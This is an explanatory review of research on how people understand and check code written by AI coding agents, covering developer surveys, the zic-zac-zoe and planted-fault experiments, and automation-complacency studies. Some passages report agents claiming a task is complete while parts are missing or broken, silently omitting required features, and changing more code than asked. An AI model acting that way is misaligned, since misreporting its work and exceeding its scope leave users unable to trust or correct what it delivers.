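# What users notice and understand about work delegated to AI agents

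## What a person has to notice and understand after handing work to an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and carries out several steps by itself, such as editing files, running code or using a web browser, and then returns finished work. A chat assistant answers in text and leaves the user to apply the answer, so a person who copies a suggested formula into a spreadsheet handles the formula and sees where it goes. Someone who delegates the whole spreadsheet to an agent may see nothing of the work until the agent returns it for review. Researchers have begun to study what people know about work they have delegated and which of its faults they find, often with programmers as subjects.

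Delegating work to agents is now common among programmers, though estimates of how common vary by survey. For *Agents on a leash* (2026), Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 people in late April 2026 and found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in its larger 2025 survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. JetBrains (2026), which sells programming tools, including agents, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's comparable weekly figure is 50%. Part of the gap probably comes from the mix of respondents, since Stack Overflow also counted students, academics and executives. But only 40% of its full-stack developers reported daily use, so occupation can't explain the whole gap. People also choose whether to answer Stack Overflow's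 annual survey, so they aren't a random sample of developers, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* gives a newer figure of 65.9% from that annual survey, but this counts coding assistants together with agents, so it isn't comparable with the 31% and 59%.

JetBrains also asked its respondents how much of the previous month's code agents had written entirely. The average was about 47%, according to ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026), a Japanese news report on the results, and 21% of developers wrote no code without AI help. These numbers are rough, since respondents picked a range and JetBrains averaged the midpoints, but they mean that about half of the code developers handle at work is code they did not write. Most developers still intend to look at it, and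 in the Stack Overflow survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

### One task, from request to acceptance

Suppose the owner of a small booking site asks a coding agent to add a feature that lets customers cancel a reservation up to 24 hours before it starts, get their deposit back, and receive an e-mail confirming the cancellation.

The owner can first learn something while writing the request. For example, "24 hours before" could refer to the customer's clock or the server's. A programmer who builds the feature by hand faces that question when writing the code that compares the two times, but an owner who delegates notices it only if they think of it beforehand or the agent stops to ask. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.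 About half (51%) said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, so they seem to know that they can learn less when they delegate.

While the agent works, the owner can follow its trace, the record of its steps, reasons and sources. In the same survey, 57% said they watch the output and intervene when needed. They intervened most often because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked for (51%). The agent may also ask for permission to run a command. This request can be the owner's only chance to catch some faults, because a command that deletes data or reads a password file may not show in the finished code.

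The agent usually returns the work with a closing summary and a diff, which shows the lines it added, changed or removed. The owner can read either, run the tests, or try the result by opening the site and cancelling a reservation. The summary is only the agent's report, and in a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that reported a task complete while parts were missing or broken. A trial run is better evidence, but only for the cases the owner tries. When asked how they review agent-written code, 63% of the surveyed developers said they compare it with the requirements, 56% inspect the diff and 38% rely on automated tests.

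People sometimes accept an agent's work without first judging it to be sound. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents produce. These answers are self-reported by volunteers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the paid survey platform Prolific, so they describe what developers believe they do. The owner will have to learn whatever they missed when a customer complains or the feature has to change. Some writers call this accumulated gap in understanding comprehension debt.

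### Understanding, detection, confidence and skill

It is easy to say that the owner "understands" the cancellation feature, or has "checked" it, and to mean any of four things.

Comprehension is how well a person can explain what a piece of work contains, why it works and what would happen if it changed. Here that would include knowing where the code sets the 24-hour limit and whether raising it to 48 would break anything else.

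Error detection is finding a fault that is present, and it can happen with almost no comprehension. If the agent's code uses the server's clock when it should use the customer's, the owner may discover this without reading any code, by trying a cancellation on a laptop set to another time zone. Someone else can explain every statement in the code correctly and never notice that it uses the wrong clock. A fair measure of detection also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every fault without telling faulty work from sound work.

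Confidence is the feeling that the work is right or wrong. It is useful when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often people are right. If a calibrated reviewer is 80% sure of each of a hundred judgments, about eighty should be correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between perceived oversight (feeling vigilant), behavioural oversight (doing things that look like checking) and effective oversight (recognising when the work needs a closer look and taking it in time). In the paper's experiment with 36 participants and a coding agent, people were often highly confident while they missed defects.

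General skill is the ability to do such tasks unaided. A good programmer could write a cancellation feature from scratch and still not know how this one works. Skill also changes more slowly than the other three. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that generating everything with AI was making their coding skills rusty, but such a decline is nearly impossible to observe in a single laboratory session. A session can show what somebody failed to learn from one task, but a low score on questions about one delegated program is weak evidence that its owner is becoming a worse programmer.

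### Faults that show and faults that do not

The wrong clock is an error of commission: the agent did something, and did it wrongly. Now suppose the agent also never wrote the code that sends the confirmation e-mail, and its summary does not mention this. That is an omission, something the task required that is absent from the result and not reported as absent. Had the summary stated that the e-mail was still to do, the work would be unfinished, but the owner would know it. (Research on automation uses the same two words for mistakes by the human. There an operator commits an omission error by failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, and a commission error by following a prompt that was wrong.)

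An omission such as the missing e-mail doesn't appear in the diff, as a wrong line would, so the owner will find it only by checking the result against the original request, item by item. Automated tests may not help much either, because an agent that left out the e-mail may well have left out a test for it.

Either kind of error can be visible or silent. If the cancellation page crashes, the owner knows at once that something is wrong and only has to find out what. A silent defect is one that no failed test, error message or visible breakage reveals, so the owner has to decide whether to look for it at all. A missing "cancel" button is an omission that anyone would spot, while the missing e-mail could go unnoticed for weeks. Whether a defect is silent also depends on the checks in place. For example, a test that cancels a booking from another time zone would reveal the wrong clock. Dissanayake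 and colleagues built their experiment on this distinction, with some of the agent's defects passing a set of automatic checks and others making the checks fail.

Before the experiment, the same researchers interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it carefully. One said they did not go through much of what the agent was doing unless it failed to work. Another recalled an AI system citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". Several realised only after something went visibly wrong that they had not been checking. Twelve interviews can't show how common this is. But if visible failures are what prompt people to check carefully, people will tend to be least careful when a defect causes no visible failure.

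### What earlier research on automation found

Long before language models, people worried that those who supervise a machine lose the means to supervise it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who must watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires a good knowledge of the process. She argued that operators develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, and that merely watching provides neither. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

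Her account of monitoring fits the review of an agent's work fairly closely. If a computer decides faster than a person, and on more dimensions, the person cannot check whether each decision is correct and can only judge whether it seems "acceptable". Forced activity does not guarantee attention either. She observed that operators whose managers require them to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She argues from earlier studies and industry practice, and ran no experiment for the paper.

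Researchers later called one part of this the "out-of-the-loop problem", the difficulty of stepping back in after a machine has been doing the work. In one experiment, they automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice, and then had the system fail. Poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The researchers attributed the loss of awareness mostly to the shift from actively working on the problem to passively taking in the system's output, and found that how much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. An agent's user who settles the plan and approves each stage may therefore be in a better position than one who sees only the result, even though both end up as reviewers.

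Automation complacency is a lapse in monitoring a machine that seems to be doing its job. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a desktop flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures. So constant reliability, which need not be high, dulled attention in this experiment. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently under every condition. The 2010 review *Complacency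 and bias in human use of automation* reports that both experts and novices show complacency, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

People who delegate work to agents also have competing tasks. One of the twelve interviewees scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. They mostly don't face the time pressure of a cockpit, because finished code doesn't change during review and a reviewer can stop, run it again, or throw it away. But plant operators spend years with one process, whereas an agent's user may get an unfamiliar piece of work every hour and start each review with no understanding of it.

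### Two expectations

Bainbridge's argument suggests that people who only review work will lose the understanding they need to oversee it. This prediction combines two claims. The first is that delegation lowers comprehension, because the reviewer skipped the decisions that build it. The second is that lower comprehension makes the reviewer miss more faults. The first can be true without the second, since an owner who knows almost nothing about the cancellation code may still catch the wrong clock with one well-chosen trial. A study in which people who delegated answer fewer questions about their code therefore supports the first claim but leaves the second open.

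The competing expectation is that tests and selective checking can substitute for understanding. Bainbridge also partly supports this view. Citing studies of vigilance, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, so automatic alarms have to do it. A software test is one such alarm. The twelve interviewees already worked somewhat like this. They looked closely when the stakes were high and let low-stakes output through, and several valued the time this saved. If they choose the right moments to look closely, reading everything would be wasted effort.

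But she also asked who notices when the alarm is broken. Tests catch only the kinds of fault somebody thought to test for, and if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misreading of the request. Deciding where to look also takes some understanding. It may take quite little, but nobody can say how much from first principles. The informative cases will be those where a fault passes every automatic check and the reviewers understand the work to different degrees.

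## A website built with an agent, and questions about its code

Testing whether delegation lowers comprehension is hard because each person ends up with different work, so the same exam can't be given to everyone. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), which compares programming with and without AI help, reports that none of 95 earlier experiments on understanding code tested people on code they had produced themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) got around this problem by having a language model write questions about each student's program as soon as the student submitted it.

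### The game and the two tools

Fifty-nine computer science students from two US colleges took part for course credit. On average, they had programmed for about five years and had used AI for programming for 16 months. The researchers dropped five who failed attention checks, which left 54. To measure background ability, each student first took a 12-question quiz on HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages that set a web page's content, appearance and behaviour. The two groups scored about the same.

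The students then had up to 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a whole row or column, but not a diagonal. The students also had to centre the page and add text showing whose turn it was or who had won. Nobody told them that they would have to answer questions about the code or extend it. Only 16% said afterwards that they had expected to extend or modify it.

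Half of the students, chosen at random, worked with Aider, an open-source agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It edited their files directly and showed the edits as a diff with a short summary. Students could accept the changes file by file or all at once, reject them, or edit the code by hand.

The other half had a chatbot that could not see their files. It answered questions about syntax with generic snippets of no more than five lines (three, according to the prompt in the paper's appendix), and it had instructions to refuse requests to write the game's logic or debug a pasted function. An ordinary chat assistant would have written the whole game on request. The researchers preferred the restricted chatbot to a group with no AI because people in an online study can quietly open ChatGPT. The experiment therefore compares delegating the code with writing most of it by hand while using a chatbot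 for syntax questions, and it doesn't show how either group would compare with people working unaided.

To score the websites, the researchers broke the requirements into 15 yes-or-no rules and counted the share that each site met. One rule is that players cannot place a symbol on an occupied square, and another is that a diagonal does not win. A second language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked the sites against the rules, and its ratings agreed almost perfectly with one researcher's on a sample of 20 sites. The rules aren't independent, since a game with no code for detecting a win fails at least five of them.

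Agent users scored higher and finished sooner than chatbot users. Among chatbot users, those who did better on the background quiz also built more accurate games. With the agent, nearly everyone scored highly whatever their background, so a teacher who saw only the finished games would have struggled to tell the stronger programmers from the weaker ones.

### What the students knew about their code

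After submitting, each student answered 12 questions without their files in view, apart from any snippet that a question displayed.

Six of these questions tested recall. In three, students had to identify names that appeared in their code. For example, a student whose file contained functions called `playTurn` and `setupLogic` might have to pick them out of a list that also included `endTurn` and `resetBoard`. In the other three, students saw two snippets that do the same job, such as two ways of centring a page, and had to pick the one from their own code.

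The remaining six questions tested reasoning. Three asked about purpose. One of these showed the function that draws the board and asked what it was for (it makes the squares on screen match the stored state of the game). The other three asked about the effect of a change. In many of the games, the JavaScript finds the line of text announcing the next turn by looking for an element labelled "status". One question asked what would happen if someone relabelled that element "game-status" and changed nothing else (the line would never update).

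| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: which names are in the code | 0.701 | 0.793 | 0.59 |
| Recall: which snippet is yours | 0.593 | 0.960 | 1.87 |
| Purpose of a snippet | 0.630 | 0.860 | 0.83 |
| Effect of a change | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.03 |

Balepur and colleagues report a Cohen's d above 0.80 for overall comprehension, in the chatbot users' favour. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. Averaging the four rows gives about 0.67 for agent users and 0.84 for chatbot users, a gap of roughly two questions in twelve. More than half of that gap comes from the questions about which snippet was the student's own. Guessing would score 0.5 on those questions, so agent users could barely recognise their code. The gap was also widest for the JavaScript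 file, which holds the game's logic (0.642 for agent users and 0.951 for chatbot users).

The experiment found no deficit among agent users on questions about the effect of a change. The paper suggests that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves without learning the code. The first explanation doesn't fit well, since chatbot users found these questions harder than any other type. It seems more likely that general knowledge was enough, because the questions show the relevant snippet and anyone who knows how JavaScript looks up an element can work out the answer without reading their own program. But with 27 people in each group and three such questions per person, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of about ten percentage points.

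The two groups did not take the same test, because GPT-5.2 wrote the questions by filling in templates, and it skipped features that a student had not attempted. It also wrote the wrong answers. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that the answer keys were right at least 94% of the time in both groups. Two people who tried 12 recall questions without seeing the underlying code scored 0.38, so the wording did not reveal the answers, though that was a small test. In the snippet questions, a decoy written by one model may be hard to tell from code written by another, but easy to tell from code that a student typed. Some of the 0.960 could come from that. The agent group's JavaScript files were also about 50% longer than the chatbot group's (125 lines on average against 83), so agent users had more to remember. Neither the decoys nor the file length would easily explain the gap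 on purpose questions, which show the student the snippet.

The agent is also dated. It ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and agent users sent it about six prompts each to build the game. *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of the platform that the experiment adapted. The five students in the pilot found the platform similar to commercial tools, but the agent, which ran on the same model, struggled with complex requests of several steps. A current agent could probably build zic-zac-zoe from a single prompt. Its users would then have fewer occasions to look at the code, though the code might be clearer, and it's hard to guess which would matter more.

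### Prompting and reviewing habits

Among the 27 agent users, students who at some point copied the task's criteria into a prompt averaged 0.654 on the comprehension questions. Those who at some point turned a criterion into code terms, for example by asking the agent to put `statusMessage` in a paragraph under the heading, averaged 0.743. Six students accepted the agent's edits automatically by typing their next prompt without deciding on them, and they averaged 0.615. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 0.777, still below the chatbot group's average.

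These numbers are a poor basis for advice because the students chose their own habits and the groups overlap. Twenty-five of the 27 students copied criteria at least once, so the average for copiers is nearly the average for everybody. The copiers also include at least seven of the nine students who used code terms.

Students who accepted changes file by file had scored higher on the background quiz than those who auto-accepted (0.714 against 0.603), and background strongly predicts comprehension. Based on a regression in the paper's appendix, that difference would account for about a third of the comprehension gap between the two groups. The rest could come from careful reviewing, or from patience or interest in the task, which nobody measured.

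Background does not explain the prompting result, because copiers and students who used code terms had almost identical quiz scores. A student has to know that the program contains something called `statusMessage` before mentioning it in a prompt, so a technical prompt may be a sign that the student already understood the code. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 0.635, the lowest of any prompting group (the copiers are lowest in the paper's text). This is probably because students who are lost are more likely to ask for an explanation, not because the explanations confused them. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz experiment, by contrast, engineers who asked for explanations were among those with stronger mastery, according to Anthropic.

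A study of more experienced programmers, however, gives reason to doubt that technical prompts and careful review always produce understanding. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) observed ten professional developers using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an unfamiliar application of 67,000 lines, and graded their explanations of the process and the result out of 14. Four developers specified implementation details in their prompts and spent more time than the others reviewing what the agent produced. They averaged 8.5. Another four, who mostly described how the interface should behave and watched the agent closely while it worked, averaged 10.8. One developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, but the developer scored zero for understanding, having not "really look[ed] at any files". The paper acknowledges that ten people are too few to establish a pattern.

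### Extending the game without the agent

In the last part of the experiment, each student had 20 minutes to add three things to their own game: a win for holding all four corners, red and blue symbols, and a reset button. Everyone now used the restricted chatbot, and students who had not used it before first had a five-minute warm-up. The researchers scored the result on 12 rules.

The agent users did slightly better at changing code, though they should have struggled if people need to understand code to change it. In the paper's summary model, which adjusts for background, their advantage was 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.163 to 0.239, a range that includes a substantial advantage for either group.

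Balepur and colleagues argue that two opposite effects cancelled out. In their model, starting from a more accurate game raised the agent users' extension score by 0.177, while weaker comprehension lowered it by 0.204. When they adjust for accuracy on the first task, the ranking reverses, with agent users scoring lower. They conclude that agents give people better code to start from but leave them less able to extend it.

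Adjusting for accuracy on the first task is a problem because the tool affects that accuracy. The adjustment roughly compares an agent user with a chatbot user whose first game was equally good. Suppose both games met 14 of the 15 rules. The chatbot user wrote most of that game by hand and is probably one of the strongest programmers in the group. The agent user may be average, since almost everyone did well with the agent. If the chatbot user then does better on the extension, that may be because the adjustment matched a strong student with a typical one. The background quiz corrects for some of this, but twelve multiple-choice questions won't capture all of a person's skill or persistence.

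This is a well-known problem in statistics. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing groups at equal values of a variable the treatment changed generally has no causal interpretation. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for such a variable "almost always a bad idea".

Still, it is sensible to ask who would do better if both started from equally good code. The raw extension scores don't show this, because half of the 12 rules fail automatically if the game has no code for placing symbols or detecting a win. A student whose first game was unfinished could lose those points despite understanding every line. A cleaner design would have repaired every game to full marks before the extension began, though this would have given some students a little code they had not seen.

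The estimated loss of 0.204 through weaker comprehension has a similar problem. *Post-Treatment Confounding in Causal Mediation Studies* (2021) points out that randomly assigning people to a tool does not randomly assign their level of an intermediate variable, which here is comprehension. Better programmers may have both understood their code well and extended it well.

The unadjusted comparison matters more to someone deciding whether to use an agent, because better starting code is part of what the agent provides. In that comparison, the experiment detected no disadvantage to using one. The students' remarks are consistent with better code helping and weaker understanding of it hurting. Several agent users said that code comments, clear function names or a modular structure made the extension easier. One of them said the code comments showed where new features should go, but not having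 fully reviewed the code made it much harder to understand everything.

### Why the students still wanted the agent

The agent users knew that they understood less. They rated their understanding lower than the chatbot users did, and across both groups these ratings explained about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. This is compatible with Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that participants were often highly confident while they missed defects, because a person can know that they have only a vague idea of how a program works and still be wrongly sure that it works.

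The students still preferred the agent. Even those who had just used the chatbot rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 for future tasks, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot and 1.9 for no AI. They gave the highest rating, 4.1, to having the option to switch between the two. These students had not yet tried the study's agent, and some of their preference surely came from irritation with a chatbot designed to refuse, which one student called "totally useless".

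Their written reasons were mostly about speed, accuracy and effort. One wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Others liked that they needed no knowledge of web programming, or that the agent already had their files and could work from vaguer instructions. Some felt no need to look at the changes because they could see the game running in a preview. One student rarely reviewed the changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". The main complaint was that the agent changed code nobody had asked it to touch.

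Other experiments suggest that the savings are real. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students used both GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and an agent on tasks of the same type. With the agent, they got about 35% more of the work right and spent about half as much of their own time, but they wanted to understand its output better. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) found that 24 developers finished 62% faster with Copilot's agent than with its question-answering mode and reported 57% less workload, but their code was not significantly more correct.

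Another student in the zic-zac-zoe experiment asked what the point of learning all this was if the AI could build the site. That was a fair question about a game they made for course credit and would never have to maintain. People who expect to maintain their code for years might have read more of the diff.

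## How much understanding is lost, and when none is

Balepur and colleagues needed different questions for each student's website. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig instead gave all 35 participants the same task of finding faults that an experimenter had planted in working code. The participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each searched code they had written, code they had produced with a chat assistant, and code they had never seen.

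### Planted faults in three programs

The participants received descriptions of three small Java tasks, each asking for a single method (a named block of code that does one job). One method removes the last line break from a text, another turns percentages into grades, and the third calculates an invoice from the customer type and order size. Each person wrote one method by hand, produced one with the assistant, and only read the description of the remaining one. They read each description before learning how they would do that task, which made it harder to skim a description in anticipation of the assistant's help.

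The experiment used a crossover design, in which everyone works under every condition. Each person's results with the assistant are compared with their own results without it, so differences in programming skill between groups can't distort the comparison. The tasks also rotated, with one person writing the invoice method by hand while another produced it with the assistant, so an easy task couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the assistant. The order varied too, giving 36 possible versions of the experiment.

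Participants believed the study was about code quality and efficiency, and nobody told them in advance that they would have to search the code for faults. After each participant's program passed the researchers' tests, the experimenter made four changes to it, such as turning a plus into a minus, reversing a condition or shifting a number by one. The changed programs still compiled but gave wrong results or crashed. The unseen program contained five faults, so that participants would not stop after finding four.

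| | Own code | Code from the assistant | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Share of markings that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found (model estimate) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the order and the person's experience, and limits the influence of a few very slow searches. The paper's figures show that people needed about 2.7 times as long per fault in unseen code as in code they had written themselves, although one sentence in the paper reverses this comparison.

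The difference between people's own code and the assistant's is much less certain. People spent an estimated 22% less time per fault on code they had written themselves, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 38%. General ability seems to have mattered more. Each extra point on a five-point self-rating of programming proficiency was associated with 37% less time per fault.

Nine participants said that generated code usually feels more like unknown code. On average, though, participants found faults in it about twice as fast as in unseen code, so they must have learned something from prompting the assistant, reading its answers and getting the code to pass the tests. Someone who sends an agent one request and accepts the result skips most of that. Like the participants given the unseen program, they have read little beyond the task description. The unseen column may therefore be a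 better guide to that person's understanding than the middle column, though this experiment did not include an agent.

### Ten minutes saved, thirty seconds lost

Programming took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the assistant, which saved about ten minutes. Searching for faults later took 30 seconds longer if the code had been written with the assistant. At that rate, the programmer could return to the code about 20 times before losing the time saved, and the extra time per visit would probably shrink after the first few.

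This calculation leaves out the faults people missed. They missed about a third of a fault more per program with the assistant's code (8.5 percentage points of the four faults in each). If fixing a missed fault later takes more than about half an hour, the saving is lost. But few programs that have passed their tests contain four faults in one method, so people would usually have fewer faults to miss in ordinary work.

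People did not use the saved time to check more thoroughly. In the screen recordings, Oertel and colleagues found no obvious difference between the checks people made with and without the assistant. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

One-method tasks probably understate how much understanding is lost. The whole program fits on a screen, so someone who has forgotten how it works can read it again in a minute or two. In a larger system, they would first have to find the right code and work out what depends on it. Three participants saw little or no difference on tasks this small but expected one on larger tasks.

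The test also came in the same session as the programming. After a month, people would remember less of both the generated code and the code they wrote by hand, so it's hard to say whether the gap would widen.

The assistant, which ran on the open model Qwen3-32B, was also fairly weak. In ten trial runs it never solved the grade task on the first attempt, so participants had to work on its output and probably learned from that. A current agent would remove most of this work, but Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model might write code closer to what developers expect, which would make it easier to follow.

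### Why doing teaches more than reviewing

People tend to remember material better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. In a typical experiment, some people read the pair "hot – cold" while others see "hot – c___" and supply the second word. Those who supplied the word remember it better later.

Something similar may have happened with the planted faults. After the search, the researchers asked participants whether they had recognised each fault they found from memory or had to think about it. Participants said they had remembered 59.3% of the faults they found in self-written code, or about two per program, compared with 34.3% in the assistant's code, or about one per program. They found the rest by other means, usually reasoning, and found more this way in the assistant's code (about two per program) than in self-written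 code (about one and a half). So the advantage of self-written code, at least in the number of faults found, came entirely from memory.

This limits how far the result applies to agents. The experimenter planted the faults after the program worked, so the author could notice that a line had changed. An agent's mistake is there from the start, so nobody has a correct version to remember. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall more than comprehension. They add that people who rated their understanding of the code higher also found faults faster, though a self-rating is weak evidence.

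Remembering the decisions behind code should be more useful than remembering its lines. Someone who writes the invoice method has to decide what happens to an order exactly on the limit between two price bands. A reviewer sees a "greater than" sign there and may not notice that there was anything to decide. A writer who remembers the decision has a reason to check it again, even if they got it wrong the first time.

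Making mistakes while programming can also teach people where to look for errors. Five participants believed their own mistakes had helped them find the planted errors, because they already knew the likely pitfalls. Two others felt reluctant to start searching because they had copied the assistant's solution and could not remember it.

People also took longer to find each fault if more of their final code came from the assistant, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Those who did both were especially slow. These people may simply have been less interested in the task. Balepur and colleagues found a similar pattern among students who pasted in the task's criteria, and the cause is uncertain there too.

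People can hand off work and still remember it. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, each with 172 people, in which letting a tool hold information improved performance on the immediate task but worsened it on a surprise memory test. When participants knew about the memory test and had to use the tool, the loss almost disappeared. This suggests that people forget partly because they don't try to remember, and that someone who expects to maintain an agent's code could remember more than participants who didn't know a test was coming.

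### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found that people learning something new understood less of it when they used AI, even though they knew they would be tested. The experiment came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The participants were 52 software engineers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library (ready-made code that programmers call from their own) for running several operations at once. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, though 29 had been coding for at least seven years.

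Participants had up to 35 minutes to write first a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors, but not writing code.

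Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Either way, the effect is fairly large (Cohen's d of 0.74) and unlikely to be chance. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average. That difference could easily be chance, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone with the assistant finished the second task, but four of the 26 people without it did not.

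According to Anthropic, the participants knew a quiz would follow but were encouraged to work as fast as possible. They were paid $150 however well they did and had no further use for Trio. Engineers who needed the library for their jobs might have tried harder to learn it.

The group without AI made more errors while programming, with a median of three per person compared with one in the AI group. People had to learn ideas that were on the quiz to fix some of these errors. For example, someone who forgets to make the program wait for an operation gets a warning, and to get rid of it they have to learn how Trio handles waiting. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions, which fits the explanation that people learn to debug by getting stuck. But the analysis by question type was exploratory, and the researchers did not vary how many errors people made.

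Typing out code did not by itself seem to improve understanding. Nine people in the AI group pasted the assistant's code and another nine retyped it by hand. Those who retyped it took longer, but their quiz scores were not notably different. If writing code teaches people something, it's probably because they have to decide what to write.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

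| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on the assistant to find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
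| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and those in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly higher than the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin describe the last three patterns as preserving learning.

That may be too strong, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts were probably more curious about Trio or better able to follow the answers. They should be compared with similar people in the other group, who may have scored well above 67%. Anthropic also says the analysis does not establish that the patterns caused the scores. Seven of the 12 high scorers wrote the code themselves, so the evidence that someone can hand over the coding and still learn as much comes from only five people.

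The people who relied on the assistant to fix and check their code took the longest and scored the lowest, so spending a long time on a task with AI did not mean learning from it. They may have struggled more from the beginning.

The experiment tested whether people learned a library, not whether they understood a particular program. An engineer might know exactly what a finished timer does but be unable to explain Trio's rules for running tasks at the same time. In the terms defined at the start, the quiz measured something between comprehension and general skill. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require even less participation from users. That seems plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it used a chat assistant rather than an agent.

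### Two experiments on inherited code

Much professional programming consists of changing code that somebody else wrote. Two experiments on this kind of work found no clear difference in understanding with and without AI.

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add two features to a 3,818-line sports application, one to record distances and one to let users add a picture. The students had 30 minutes for each, working without AI on the first and with GitHub Copilot on the second. They could accept Copilot's suggestions as they typed or ask it questions in a chat window. With Copilot they passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it, and finished the first part of the task in about half the time.

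After each feature, the students answered eight questions about the application, such as which files to change to add a new error message, or what would happen if someone removed a certain block of code. They averaged 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.27 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher.

The order of the two conditions is a serious weakness. Half of the students should have started with Copilot, but all of them used it second, after half an hour in the same application and a first round of questions about it. Their greater familiarity with the application should have raised their scores. The scores did not rise, perhaps because Copilot reduced what the students learned and familiarity made up for it. Qiao and colleagues raise this possibility but also point out that the students may have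 been tired by the second round.

The eight students with the higher scores also worked differently with Copilot. They went back to look at the code after writing some about 11 times each, compared with two or three times for the other seven. They spent 8% of their time looking at Copilot's responses, while the lower scorers spent 24%. This fits the idea that people learn more by working on code than by reading answers about it, but again, better programmers may just work that way. One student passed all 13 tests after copying Copilot's first solution but scored only 5 points on the questions.

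In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 21 students to two groups, which avoided the problem of order. The students had up to two hours to add user registration to an online shop with about 250 files, at least five of which had to be changed. One group could use the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, and the other could only search the web. Six of the 11 students with ChatGPT finished, as did four of the 10 without it.

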